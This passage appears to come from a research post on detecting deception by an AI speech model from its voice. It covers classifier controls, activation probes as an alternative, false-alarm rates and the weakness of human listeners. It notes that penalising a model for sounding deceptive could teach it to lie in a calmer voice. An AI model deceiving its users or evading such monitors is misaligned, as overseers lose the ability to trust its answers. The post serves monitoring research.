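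The classifier must also beat one trained only on transcripts. Here the transcripts are the same in every condition, so the text classifier should do no better than chance. If it does better, the words must have differed somewhere, perhaps because the model added an apology. In free conversation, the text classifier may do well because lies and truths contain different words. If it is right 80% of the time and adding the audio raises that to 81%, the voice has contributed at most one percentage point.

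A plain cascade makes a good negative control. Its synthesiser receives the same sentence and no style instruction in all four conditions, so no classifier should distinguish the conditions from the audio. If one can, the recording procedure has a flaw.

### Is it worth trying?

This test is reasonable to run because journalists, regulators and customers can record a model's voice but usually have no access to its activations. It requires few resources on open models, and software could detect a cue too subtle for people to hear. Some models give their speech generators more than the text, so a positive result is possible.

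Developers have less reason to rely on the voice because they can probe the model's activations. The speech generator can only pass on information it receives from those activations, so a probe has access to at least as much information as the voice carries, without the noise added by sampling audio tokens.

When lies are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false, which is a bigger practical problem. The best Columbia classifier caught about 67% of lies, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 17.5% of true answers. Suppose a detector did equally well on a model that deceives in one reply out of 1,000. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 67 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 17,500 false alarms, so about one alarm in 260 would be correct.

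The absence of an alarm would also be weak evidence that the model is honest. An update could accidentally remove the vocal cue, and a developer who penalised a model for sounding deceptive might teach it to deceive in a calmer voice.

Listeners' instincts can't replace a detector. The Columbia interviewers were more likely to believe answers that were spoken faster, but speaking rate didn't differ significantly between lies and truths across all speakers. A model can produce fast, fluent speech whatever the content.
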